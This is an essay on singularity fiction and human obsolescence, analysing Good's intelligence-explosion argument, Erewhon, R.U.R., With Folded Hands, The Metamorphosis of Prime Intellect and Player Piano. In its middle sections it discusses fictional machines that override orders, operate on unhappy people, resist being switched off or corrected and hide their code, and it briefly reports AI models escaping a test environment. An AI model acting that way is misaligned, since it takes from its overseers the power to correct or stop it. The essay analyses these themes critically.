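# The technological singularity and human obsolescence in fiction

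## What the singularity and human obsolescence mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so fast that people living before it cannot predict what follows. Human obsolescence is the loss of human usefulness when machines, or people much cleverer than the rest, do what ordinary humans used to do. Either could happen without the other, since machines could make most workers redundant without runaway growth in intelligence, and a singularity could in principle leave people with work to do. Fiction writers have often combined the two because a singularity is an obvious cause of obsolescence.

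In mathematics, a singularity is a point where the graph of an equation runs off towards infinity and stops giving useful results, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computer pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". He paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence and gave no date, so it is hard to tell which words were von Neumann's. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function takes on almost every possible value, over and over, rather than settling on one value or climbing steadily to infinity.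 If the two men meant the phrase strictly, which they may not have, they had in mind a future that could not be predicted from present trends, rather than a curve that shoots upwards.

Ulam's sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea. People have continued to use the term in different ways, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses. The loose sense is only that ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, which Chalmers adopts, is an explosion of intelligence caused by machines designing better machines.

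Several other terms recur in this fiction. A *superintelligence* is a mind, machine or otherwise, that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests as a standard a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which an intelligent system designs a better version of itself, which then does the same. *Intelligence amplification* means raising human intelligence through drugs, surgery, genes or a link to computers. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, surgeons raise the intelligence of Charlie Gordon, a man with a very low IQ.

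*Uploading* means copying a person's mind into a computer and running it there. Early in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man wakes up and realises that he is the copy. A *posthuman* is a being descended or built from humans, with abilities far outside the human range, such as the colonies of intelligent cells that people turn into in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985). In a *post-scarcity economy*, such as that of the Culture, the interstellar society in Iain M. Banks's novels, goods are so plentiful that people need neither work nor money to have them.

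### Good's argument

Most later accounts of the singularity start from a few sentences by Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spends most of his paper on how a brain-like machine might work, but the argument that made it famous is short:

1. Suppose a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Good calls it ultraintelligent.
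2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any human designer.
3. People designed the machine, so a machine of its quality lies within the reach of human designers. The machine can reach further than they can, and so it can design something better than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

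Good left the third step implicit, and Chalmers spelled it out. Good concluded from the full argument that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Many quotations stop there and omit his condition, which appears in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces the whole passage: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good added that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He did not oppose the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. In 1959 he had already predicted that once machines design better machines, people will hand the problems of science over to them and no longer need to work. He thought the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines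 handle the situation.

Chalmers lays out the argument in three premises: there will be AI of human level, people will soon extend it to AI above human level, and that AI will soon lead to superintelligence. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning wars, disasters, a decision not to build such AI, or anything else that stops a system from using its capacities. The conclusion therefore holds only if no defeater intervenes. Good was wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but that error does not undermine the reasoning about what such a machine would do.

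The weak point in the argument is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 per cent more capable than its maker, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as capable as the original machine. Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail is that the gains halve each time. If they are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on for ever, the total improvement never passes 22 per cent. Each machine still builds a better one, as Good said it would, but there is no explosion. Good's definition of the machine does not determine which of these cases is the real one.

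Another objection is that intelligence is not one quantity, so "more intelligent than its maker" has no clear meaning. Chalmers reasonably replies that the argument can do without intelligence if some narrower ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself, and if other abilities that people care about rise with it. Anyone making the argument must then show this link for each of those other abilities. Chalmers finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

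He also separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which requires no gain in intelligence. Suppose that designers need two years of their own thinking time to double the speed of a computer, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but machines could still get much faster than brains before they reach the physical limit, and much singularity fiction depends on that difference in speed.

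### Three kinds of obsolescence

Good's argument does not cover what happens to the people who fall behind. They may become obsolete economically, when no one pays for their work; intellectually, when no one needs their thinking; or politically, when no one needs their consent. Stories tend to treat these losses as one, but each has happened alone, or nearly alone, in history.

Humans could stop being needed for their labour, their thinking or their consent, and one of these could happen before the others. Charles Darwin lived on family money and investments and never held a paid scientific post. Gentlemen like him had no need to sell their labour, but they sat in Parliament and did a fair share of Victorian science. A whole population might live the same way off machines that it owned. In chess, programs have improved so much since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in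 1997 that nobody needs a grandmaster to find the best move. Grandmasters still earn money from playing and teaching, and they vote like anyone else. In the Soviet Union, Stalin's police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, and put them to work on aircraft in prison design bureaus. The state badly needed their labour and expertise, but it did not need their consent.

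None of these examples is complete. Other people's work paid for Darwin's leisure, chess is a single skill, and the Soviet state could hold its engineers only as long as guards obeyed orders. The guards matter most because rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and have had to keep at least some of them willing. Machines that could do all of that work would remove leverage that people have over their governments even where they cannot vote. Economic obsolescence can therefore lead to political obsolescence, but it need not, so a story in which it does has to show how.

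### Two forerunners

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) is about a traveller who reaches a country without advanced machinery. Some centuries earlier, a professor had persuaded its people that machines would supplant the human race, and they scrapped every machine that had not been in use for more than 271 years. The novel includes extracts from the professor's book, which argues from evolution. Consciousness arose on an earth that had once shown no sign of it, he reasons, so the fact that machines lack it now is little evidence that they always will. He adds that machines have changed more in a few centuries than animals have in ages. They need human help to reproduce, but red clover needs bees, and nobody denies that clover reproduces. He also doubts that humans can stay in control, because a great many people already spend their lives tending machines and a society that feeds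 itself by machinery cannot safely stop using it.

The last point has aged best because it requires no conscious machine or rebellion, only buyers who each prefer the better model. Butler also includes an opposing Erewhonian writer, who argues that machines are extra limbs and that a man with a spade has simply lengthened his arm. On that view, machines will extend people's abilities rather than replace them. Some reviewers thought the chapters mocked Darwin, which Butler denied. According to SF Encyclopedia, the "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt behind the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, alludes to *Erewhon*.

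Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) starts with people losing their economic role. It introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers out of a living substance and sells them cheaply. Its manager, Domin, promises that within ten years goods will cost next to nothing and nobody will have to work. But people stop having children. Alquist, the factory's builder, thinks this is because they have become unnecessary, with no labour or hardship left and nothing to do but enjoy themselves. Meanwhile, governments arm the robots and use them as soldiers. The robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

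In Čapek's world, people stop having children before the killing starts, so the human race is already dying out in comfort. He does not really explain why. His characters offer moral reasons, but the audience must take it on trust that people without work would stop having children. Charles Darwin, for example, did not need a wage and had ten. Čapek did see clearly how one loss can follow another. His people give up work because that is pleasant, then fighting because that is convenient, and so have nothing left to bargain with when they later want a say.

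### The word in 2026

For most of its history, the singularity was a future event that people expected or ridiculed. In 2026 several heads of AI companies began to say that it was already happening. "We are now, like, in the singularity," said Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in a podcast interview published on 25 July. Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, agreed with Altman. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said much the same on 17 October to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In the speech, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he credits "researchers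 and science fiction authors" with forecasting the event. All three men have a commercial interest in the claim.

Many experts disputed Altman's claim. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* collects several replies, including one from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed it himself. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that present systems neither improve themselves nor surpass human intelligence, the two criteria that matter. Models do not improve themselves, they say, because training fixes their internal numbers and they cannot change them in use. They do not surpass human intelligence because human and machine intelligence do not lie on the same scale.

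Neither reason is quite enough. Good's machine only has to design its successor, not alter itself, and AI systems already do part of that work. Chalmers answered the objection that intelligence has no single scale by replacing intelligence in the argument with a narrower, self-amplifying ability. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) gives a better reason for doubt. It reported in August that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. As long as they do, the speed of the loop in Good's argument depends partly on people.

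The two sides also use the word "singularity" in different senses. Altman has a case in Chalmers's loose sense but not yet in the core sense, and in a June 2025 essay he wrote only of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. Some doubt that anyone will be able to name the date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Shivam also quotes, compares the event to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may cross the point of no return without noticing. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, expects no single moment that later generations will call the singularity, and certainly not one in this decade.

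Fiction writers need not predict when the singularity will happen, so they can decide what has happened and work out who is still needed. Eight groups of works, written between 1947 and 2026, are worth reading closely because each isolates a different way people cease to matter. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* and Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* are about machines that look after people so thoroughly that they have nothing left to do. The workers in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* keep an income but lose their purpose. Vernor Vinge writes about minds that ordinary people cannot understand, and Daniel Keyes and Ted Chiang write about humans who acquire such minds and humans who do not. The citizens in Banks's fiction have everything they want under machines wiser than they are, while the humans in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* face an economy they cannot take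 part in. Marshall Brain's *Manna* and Hao Jingfang's *Folding Beijing* deal with where a society puts people whose work it does not need. *AI 2027* and *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* attach dates to people's loss of importance and present their stories as forecasts.

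## With Folded Hands and The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect: machines that serve people too completely

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, two years after Hiroshima, people lose their jobs in an ordinary way, to a better product. The hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers until a rival firm opens a shop there selling small black machines called humanoids. Their slogan is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them asks Underhill to sign over everything he owns in return for its service, because "human enterprise is no longer necessary". He refuses, but his salesmen start to leave and his bank calls in its loans. When he spends the last of his cash on a stock of toys, he finds the humanoids giving toys away. Soon they own most of the business property in town and are pulling it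 down to make parks.

Domin, the factory manager in *R.U.R.*, had made much the same promise. Williamson asks what such machines would do next, once they could move freely through people's homes.

### What each clause takes away

The slogan is also the Prime Directive, the rule that governs every humanoid. The rest of the story shows the consequences of following each clause. Sam Moskowitz reprinted the story in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*.

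The humanoids take serving people to mean doing everything for them. They rebuild Underhill's house with doors that have no handles, because they consider opening doors a service, and he has to call one of them to get into his own bathroom. They also teach the violin to his daughter Gay, who had hoped to be a great musician. Nobody forbids her to play, but she gives it up because no amount of practice would make her as good as her new teachers.

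The humanoids take away far more to *guard* people from harm. They plan to stop people driving. They remove the lathe and drill from Underhill's workshop and offer him equipment for shaping soft plastic. His son loses his football, skates and pocketknife. Even wooden blocks are too hard and might splinter. His wife, Aurora, loses her kitchen knives and sewing needles. She also loses her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life, and her novels, because they deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. On a planet where the humanoids have worked longer, they have banned scientific research because laboratories can produce dangerous things.

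The clause about *obeying* does not protect people from all this, because the humanoids follow an order only if it does not interfere with guarding someone. They obey small orders, and at first one of them says it will leave the house if Aurora asks. Weeks later, when she is in tears and wants to be rid of them, the humanoid at Underhill's elbow replies that its function is to serve all men forever.

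The humanoids' slogan doesn't mention happiness, but they speak constantly of people's "safety and happiness", so they evidently count unhappiness as a harm. If someone is miserable under their care, they have failed to guard that person, and they treat the misery with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. They can justify the surgery by their slogan only because they interpret "harm" very broadly and "obey" very narrowly, so the common description of such machines as too literal doesn't fit them.

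Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His discoveries in physics had led to a war that wrecked his home planet, Wing IV, and he no longer trusted people. Politicians there wanted fighting machines so that they could loot other worlds. He therefore built a single brain, the Central, to run every humanoid, and designed it so that no human could tamper with the directive. Years later a man crossed a burning wilderness to shoot him. The humanoids operated on the man, who afterwards lay in bed smiling and said how much he liked them. Sledge went to see what his machines had done to everyone else, came back to change the directive, and found that his safeguards stopped him too.

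Sledge had exempted himself from the humanoids' care: they were not to touch him, enter his home or interfere with his freedom unless he asked. They respected this for decades, except when he became a threat. With Underhill's help he builds a weapon to destroy the Central from over a hundred light-years away, but when he fires it nothing happens. The humanoids had known about the weapon and shielded the Central, and they let him finish because they wanted the device as a source of power. One of them explains that his exemption is "subordinate to the Prime Directive". Sledge collapses. Because he is now harmless, the exemption applies again, and the humanoids do nothing until he gasps that he gives it up. The next day he is cheerful and doesn't know he ever invented anything. Underhill, terrified, assures his driver that he is perfectly happy too and that the humanoids won't have to operate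 on him.

### Asimov's laws in a machine that can do anything

Williamson was answering other writers. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation for a libertarian science fiction award that the story won in 2018, treats the story as an example of how science fiction authors comment on one another's work. The obvious target is Isaac Asimov, who had set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the same magazine five years earlier. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that Williamson's slogan makes the same basic points more briefly. Unlike the slogan, Asimov's laws specify which law takes priority,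 but they rank protecting people above obeying them, just as the humanoids do.

Roger Williams, a programmer, wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. Williams gives the Three Laws to a computer, Prime Intellect, and then removes every limit on what it can do. Its maker, Lawrence, builds the laws in so deeply that nobody can strip them out for military use. The laws get their first real test when a gunman fires at Lawrence in a television studio. Prime Intellect then refuses to appear with him in public again, even on a direct order, because another gunman might be waiting. Lawrence could probably edit out the association between studios and snipers, but he is too proud of the machine to do it.

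In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the computer's chips use a quirk of physics to send signals instantly. Shown the test data, the machine works out in under a minute that the same effect can move and rearrange matter anywhere. Lawrence hurriedly adds three rules. The machine accepts the rules against altering a person without permission and against reading people's minds to predict what they will do. It rejects the third, against altering a person's surroundings without permission, because it has already found a hospital with patients it could help.

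Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and riddled with cancer, is dying of a morphine overdose in hospital. Prime Intellect restarts her heart, removes the morphine molecule by molecule and starts on the tumours, but then runs short of computing power. The First Law forbids it to let her die through inaction, so it copies its own circuits into a block of silicon and becomes about ten times as powerful. It sets off Good's intelligence explosion to keep one patient alive, whereas the usual motive is someone's wish for a cleverer machine. With the extra power it learns from a medical encyclopaedia that Caroline's underlying trouble is old age, which will kill everybody, so the First Law now requires it to save everybody.

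Lawrence could still have tried the circuit breakers in the basement. He knows he should, and he can't bring himself to do it.

### Arguing a machine out of its position

Six centuries later, nobody dies or goes without anything. In an event people call the Change, Prime Intellect turned the physical universe into a simulation that they can rearrange as they like. Lawrence says most of them are glad to be rid of pain and death, but Caroline, young again, is a "Death Jockey". She signs contracts that require the machine to let her suffer and be killed for sport, and it restores her only at the moment of death.

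Williams explains how a machine bound by the First Law can agree to this. For any possible action it works out a ratio:

(harm under the law from acting) ÷ (harm under the law from not acting)

If the ratio drops below 1, Prime Intellect has to intervene. When a player changes her mind halfway through being killed, the ratio for rescuing her is about 1.06, so breaking the contract counts as slightly worse than honouring it, and the machine does not intervene. The ratio was once 1.12. It fell to 0.99 after Caroline used a contract with no time limit to destroy the mind of AnneMarie, the nurse who used to steal her painkillers, and it recovered only when players had to set a time limit.

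Caroline eventually tracks Lawrence down to blame him, and finds him as helpless as she is. Prime Intellect has shut him out of its controls and lets him only watch. He shows her the ratio for reversing the Change, which stands at 4.6. It had been 37 before AnneMarie's ruin. Part of the reason for the decline is that the machine has no fixed definition of a human being. It has watched people turn into animals, give up bodies altogether or stimulate their own pleasure centres without end, and it treats them all as human because they started out human and still ask it for things. Caroline objects that this is circular. Then she uses it, speaking to the machine while Williams gives the reading after each step:

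1. She has not considered herself human since the Change, because a human being needs something to resist and work for. The ratio falls to 3.8.
2. Reversing the Change might make some people human again, though it is too late for those like AnneMarie. It falls to 3.2.
3. Nobody who starts stimulating their own pleasure centre ever comes back, and the machine must help anyone who asks for it. It falls to 2.8.
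4. People now have unlimited time, so in the end all of them will do it. It falls to 1.4.
5. Everyone will then be dead or no longer human, and the Change will have caused more death than it prevented. The ratio swings about and settles at 1.12.

Lawrence says he agrees with her, which brings the reading to 1.002. Then he asks the machine to start stimulating his own pleasure centre, one neuron at a time. The reading drops to 0.999 and the world disintegrates.

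The fourth step is the weakest, though it changes the ratio more than any other. If each person had a 1 per cent chance per century of giving in, half would be gone after about 6,900 years and nearly all eventually. But the people who hold out longest are probably those the idea repels. If the chance instead halved every century, the losses would never pass 2 per cent of the population. Caroline gives no reason to expect the first pattern rather than the second. Her opening claim is little better as evidence, since it describes only one unhappy woman, and it matters only because Lawrence never settled what "human" meant.

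Lawrence warned Caroline that Prime Intellect lacked the resources to undo the Change and would most likely freeze for good. In the last chapter the two of them wake, young and naked, on an Earth with no other people and no trace of civilisation, and set about having children. Humans had by then outnumbered the inhabitants of four hundred alien worlds, which Prime Intellect had shut down as a possible danger to humans. Everyone else is now gone, and nobody asked them. Caroline and Lawrence decided what was good for everyone else, just as the machine did, and it is hard to see why they had a better right to.

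### One climber, two sets of rules

| | The humanoids | Prime Intellect |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Serve, obey and guard from harm | Asimov's Three Laws, with late additions on consent and mind-reading |
| If someone orders something dangerous | Protection wins | Protection wins until the machine can reverse death, after which the order usually wins |
| If people are unhappy | Surgery | They may do as they like, including hurt themselves |
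| Who can change the rule | Nobody | Nobody, though argument can change how the machine applies it |

Suppose a climber asks to go up a high cliff without a rope. The humanoids would refuse, because she might fall. They would certainly take her climbing shoes, as they took a boy's skates, and perhaps offer her a low wall of soft plastic. If she slipped away to the cliff, they would bring her back, as they do Underhill's son when he runs off. If she kept grieving for the mountains, they would operate, and she would wake with no wish to climb. The humanoids could then claim to have kept every clause of the directive, because they had served and guarded her and she no longer gave any orders that they would disobey.

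In its first weeks, Prime Intellect would also have refused, as it did when Lawrence wanted to go back to the studio. After the Change it would agree. It can put her back together if she falls, so the First Law gives it little reason to refuse, and the Second Law requires it to do as she asks. If she doesn't want it to catch her, she can sign a contract with a time limit. Halfway up she might panic and scream for help, and at 1.06 the machine would leave her there. She would fall and feel all of it before the machine restored her.

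Whether the climber has got what she wanted depends on why she climbs. If she wanted to risk her life, she no longer can. But most climbers use ropes and still find the sport worthwhile, even though a slip won't kill them. They care about the difficulty, the view and the other climbers, all of which Prime Intellect could leave unchanged. Caroline believes that nothing matters without real danger, and the novel's conclusion depends on that belief, though it reflects only one temperament.

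### Bad rules, no way back, or too much of everything

The rules are bad. If Sledge had written "guard people from harms they have not chosen", Aurora could have kept her needles and her novels. Lawrence's definition of "human" left out aliens, so the machine shut down four hundred living worlds. But no one can be expected to foresee every such case. Sledge saw his mistake when he toured his planet, and he knew roughly what to change. If the Central had let him change it, the story would have ended there, after a bad few years for the people of Wing IV.

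This makes the lack of any way to revoke the rules the more serious fault, and a protective rule tends to produce that fault by itself. If a machine that must not allow harm through inaction concludes that people would come to harm if its rule were weakened, it must stop anyone from weakening it, even if ordered to stand aside, because preventing harm outranks obeying orders. Sledge made his machines' rules unchangeable on purpose, while Prime Intellect worked out from the First Law that it had to protect its own. It even refuses to show Lawrence its rewritten code, because the ratio for showing him stands at 1.065. Neither machine is docile enough to explain how to control it, which was the condition Good had placed on his hopes.

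A switch would not have solved everything, because someone would have had to control it. The politicians on Wing IV would have used theirs to start looting, and the generals who visited Lawrence wanted a weapon. Lawrence had a switch for an hour or so but was too fond of his machine to use it. A switch is useful only if others can trust the people who control it to use it, and both inventors locked their machines because they could not think of anyone they trusted to do so.

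The case against abundance itself is weaker. The best evidence is Gay, who stops playing the violin even though the humanoids' rules allow it. But she is a child who wanted to be a great musician, and children still learn chess although no human can beat the best programs. In Williams's novel most people seem content, and the reader mainly hears from someone who isn't. Williamson himself may have had doubts, since Kirkus Reviews found *The Humanoids*, the full-length sequel he wrote soon afterwards, more hopeful than the original. Some people would probably feel useless beside machines that did everything better, a problem Iain M. Banks treats at far greater length in his Culture novels, but that doesn't mean they would be better off poor.

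### Would a machine that respected autonomy do better?

An obvious reply to both stories is that the inventors forgot about autonomy, people's right to run their own lives. A machine that gave autonomy proper weight would warn the climber about loose rock and then let her climb, and it would let Aurora eat her sweets. It would also have let Caroline die for good if she still wanted to after thinking it over, so she would not have needed to end everyone else's life too.

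The stories partly anticipate this. Sledge's exemption is a right to autonomy, and it works until he tries to do something the humanoids object to. Ranking that right higher would have saved him, but he was trying to switch off the protectors of every inhabited planet they had reached, which would have affected everyone living there. The humanoids can also change what people want, and a machine that can rewrite people's wishes can respect them all without ever refusing anyone. Prime Intellect is not allowed to rewrite wishes, and it gives autonomy real weight, but that weight is 1.06, and one bad case is enough to push it below 1. It also has no answer for people who freely choose something that ends their ability to choose.

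These are good objections to treating autonomy as one more value to weigh. They are weaker against a design that also limits what the machine may do on its own initiative and lets people correct it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in their training, tries to combine all three. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, the model should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. The climber would get her advice, presumably with a warning about the risk. If she were stuck on the cliff, the model should at least give her basic safety information or direct her to the emergency services.

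The constitution differs from Asimov most sharply over inaction. Its few absolute prohibitions restrict the model's own actions and don't require it to prevent the same things everywhere, so it can always comply by declining to act, whereas Prime Intellect could not have declined to treat Caroline. The constitution also gives very high priority to not undermining people's ability to correct the model or shut it down, which is where Sledge's design did most harm. It accepts people's reliance on the model where they would endorse it on reflection. On reflection, Gay might well have rejected her violin teachers, and Lawrence his last request.

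All this describes what the company wants, and a model may not behave that way. "Generally lean towards autonomy" still requires weighing autonomy against caution, and a developer worried about lawsuits or bad publicity could shift the balance towards caution without changing the wording. If the model only gives advice, the shift does little harm, because the climber can ignore the advice and go anyway. It would do much more harm if the machine also controlled her front door and her car.

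## Player Piano: a working class replaced by machines

In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), engineers install machines because they make refrigerators more cheaply and with fewer faults than people did, not to look after anyone. During a third world war that ended ten years before the story opens, most American workers left to fight, and the managers who stayed learned to run the factories without them. When the soldiers came home, the managers no longer needed them. The soldiers rioted, and the government jailed thousands under new laws against sabotage.

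The novel's hero, Paul Proteus, manages the factory complex at Ilium, an invented town in upstate New York. The managers and engineers live north of the river, near the machines, and nearly everyone else lives south of it, in Homestead. Few people cross, and Vonnegut writes that blowing up the bridge would hardly disturb anyone's day.

### How the country runs

EPICAC XIV, a computer that fills 31 chambers of the Carlsbad Caverns, decides how many lamps, door knobs and dinner plates the country will make and what they will cost. It also decides how many engineers and managers the country needs, and which test scores will separate useful people from useless ones. Businesses remain in private hands, but a committee of industrialists coordinates them so that they don't waste effort competing. The government taxes the machines and people's incomes, and uses the money to employ anyone who can't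 do a job better than a machine and has no other income. They can join the Army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, whose members call themselves the "Reeks and Wrecks". Early in the novel, about forty of them stand around a pothole two feet wide while one man fills it.

Test scores determine who escapes this. A man in a Homestead saloon says that 600 local teenagers competed for 27 college places. Anyone can look up anyone else's IQ at the police station. A machine turns each graduate's marks into a profile, which is recorded as holes in a card, and personnel machines match the cards to jobs.

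People still vote, and they have elected a handsome television performer who never finished high school. He reads speeches that other people write, while EPICAC and a national board do the planning. The voters have therefore lost political as well as economic importance, although they keep all their formal rights.

The displaced workers do well materially. When the Shah of Bratpuhr, a foreign ruler on a state visit, asks to see how an average man lives, the personnel machines select Edgar Hagstrohm of the Corps. His wife, Wanda, has an oven that cooks supper in 28 seconds and an ultrasonic washer that cleans clothes almost as fast. The Shah's interpreter asks what she is in such a hurry to get to. "Live!" says the manager of the housing estate, and Wanda, blushing, says that she watches a lot of television. The washer broke a month ago, and she has been doing the laundry in a tub, which she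 rather likes because it gives her something to do. After the visitors leave, she tells Edgar that nobody needs her.

### Rudy Hertz's hands

As a new graduate, Paul went with two friends to a machine shop to record a lathe operator at work. The foreman chose his best man, Rudy Hertz, who was close to retirement. They wired a recorder to his lathe's controls, recorded him making a shaft for a small electric motor, and then took him across the street for a beer. Hertz didn't quite understand what the instruments were for, but he was proud that they had picked him.

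A loop of that tape now drives fifty lathes. Paul can use it to make one shaft or a thousand, and each extra shaft requires steel and electricity but none of Hertz's time. Before the recording, Hertz earned a wage for his skill because he had to machine each shaft himself. The tape reproduces his movements from one afternoon without any understanding of lathes, but the factory had only ever paid him for his movements.

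Paul later meets Hertz, who is now old and a little senile, in the saloon. Hertz is delighted to see him. He puts a nickel in the player piano in Paul's honour and points at the keys going up and down by themselves. He says you can almost see a ghost sitting there, playing his heart out. Hertz doesn't connect the ghost with himself. But younger men at the bar, who lost their jobs in mid-career, watch Paul with open resentment.

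The recording device in *Player Piano* was real. Miller's Book Review traces the novel to Vonnegut's public relations job at General Electric in Schenectady in the late 1940s. Historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes a "record-playback" system that engineers there had built to capture a machinist's movements on magnetic tape. In a 1973 interview with *Playboy*, Vonnegut recalled seeing an automatic machine cut rotors for jet engines. He thought the idea made perfect sense but was "too bad for the human beings who got their dignity from their jobs".

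### Bud Calhoun's gadget

Bud Calhoun manages Ilium's petroleum terminal, and only three people in town earn more. He can't stop inventing things, and one of his devices runs the whole terminal better than he did. The personnel machines then abolish his job classification, putting him and 71 others out of work. The company's suggestion scheme awards him $500 for the device, its biggest prize of the year.

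Paul thinks Bud should be a designer and would be better at it than the people in the national laboratory. But Bud's test showed no aptitude for design, and the machines classify him by his card. He can't work as a lubrication engineer either, because Ilium's quota of one is already filled.

While Bud is in the outer office asking Paul for any job at all, he watches the secretary, Katharine Finch, clear a visitor through the factory gate. Paul mentions that such decisions are the biggest part of her job, and Bud calculates that they cost about $2,700 a year in staff time. Within a minute he has designed a box with nine buttons and two lights that could make the decisions for less than $100. Katharine, who is fond of him, protests that her decisions take more thought than any machine could give them, and ends up in tears. Paul suggests pinning a note about the policy to the guardhouse wall,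 but Bud finds that solution drab.

Unlike Hertz, who didn't understand what the recording would do, Bud understands the effects of his gadgets and keeps inventing them anyway, partly because he enjoys it and partly because other people always suffer most of the harm. But his own dismissal is a poor example of what automation does. His talent is as scarce as ever, and in an ordinary economy a rival firm would hire him or he would start a company. Vonnegut's economy has no rival firms, and a punched card counts for more than the judgment of everyone who has seen Bud's work. A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine argues that this corporate order fits the present better than Orwell's or Huxley's, "with few facts changed", but the absence of competition is a large fact to change. Bud's 71 colleagues have a stronger complaint, since they may have had no second talent to sell.

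No machine in the novel invents anything, and Bud's creativity is genuine, but it fails to protect him because a device has to be invented only once. The roboticist Robin Murphy's reading of the book is therefore only half right. In an interview with Public Radio Tulsa (2023), Murphy took its main theme to be that individual intelligence and creativity are a comforting lie people tell themselves about why machines can't replace them.

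### Income without dignity

James Lasher, a chaplain to the Corps who also trained as an anthropologist, explains what the people of Homestead have lost. Before the war he used to tell his congregation that their part in the economy was nothing compared with their relation to God. Then the engineers took that part away, and most of the congregation found they had almost nothing left. They want dignity, which he calls "the feeling of being needed on earth".

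A government cheque can replace a lost income but not lost dignity, because a cheque that goes to everyone out of work doesn't show that anyone needs the recipient. The Corps tries to make the men feel needed by attaching tasks to the money, but forty men working on one pothole can see that one could do the job. When Paul's car breaks down, one of the men cuts a new gasket from the sweatband of his hat and gets the car running in five minutes. Paul gives him five dollars, and although the man draws a government wage, he says it is the first money he has earned in five years.

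Vonnegut subjects the people whom machines have replaced to so many other humiliations that it is hard to tell how much of their misery comes from lack of work. Payroll machines spend nearly all of Edgar Hagstrohm's wages on a house, furniture and insurance that they select for him. He controls about thirty dollars, and he envies a man he hears about who once blew all his money on an electric organ. Anyone can find out that Edgar's IQ is 83, and he has no way of raising it. The government could pay him in cash and close the IQ files without creating any jobs, and he would probably be much happier.

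Rudy Hertz is also out of work, but he is a pensioner whom nobody expects to have a job, and he is the most cheerful man in the saloon. *Changing Identity* (2014), a study of German survey data by the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they had no more work than before. Part of the pain of being out of work therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect. Lasher similarly blames generations of teaching people to worship competition and usefulness. If that is the cause, the pain might fade among people who grow up without the expectation, though the novel gives little sign of this. The teenagers in the saloon can't remember the old days, yet they don't seem to like the new ones much.

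### The rebels who mend the machines

Lasher and Ed Finnerty, an engineer who has quit his job, organise a rebellion called the Ghost Shirt Society. They take the name from the Ghost Dance movement of 1890, whose followers wore shirts they believed would stop the US Army's bullets. Paul joins them as a figurehead. A public letter, written by someone else but signed with his name, asks that people go back to work as controllers of machines and that nobody introduce a new machine without first considering its effect on people's lives.

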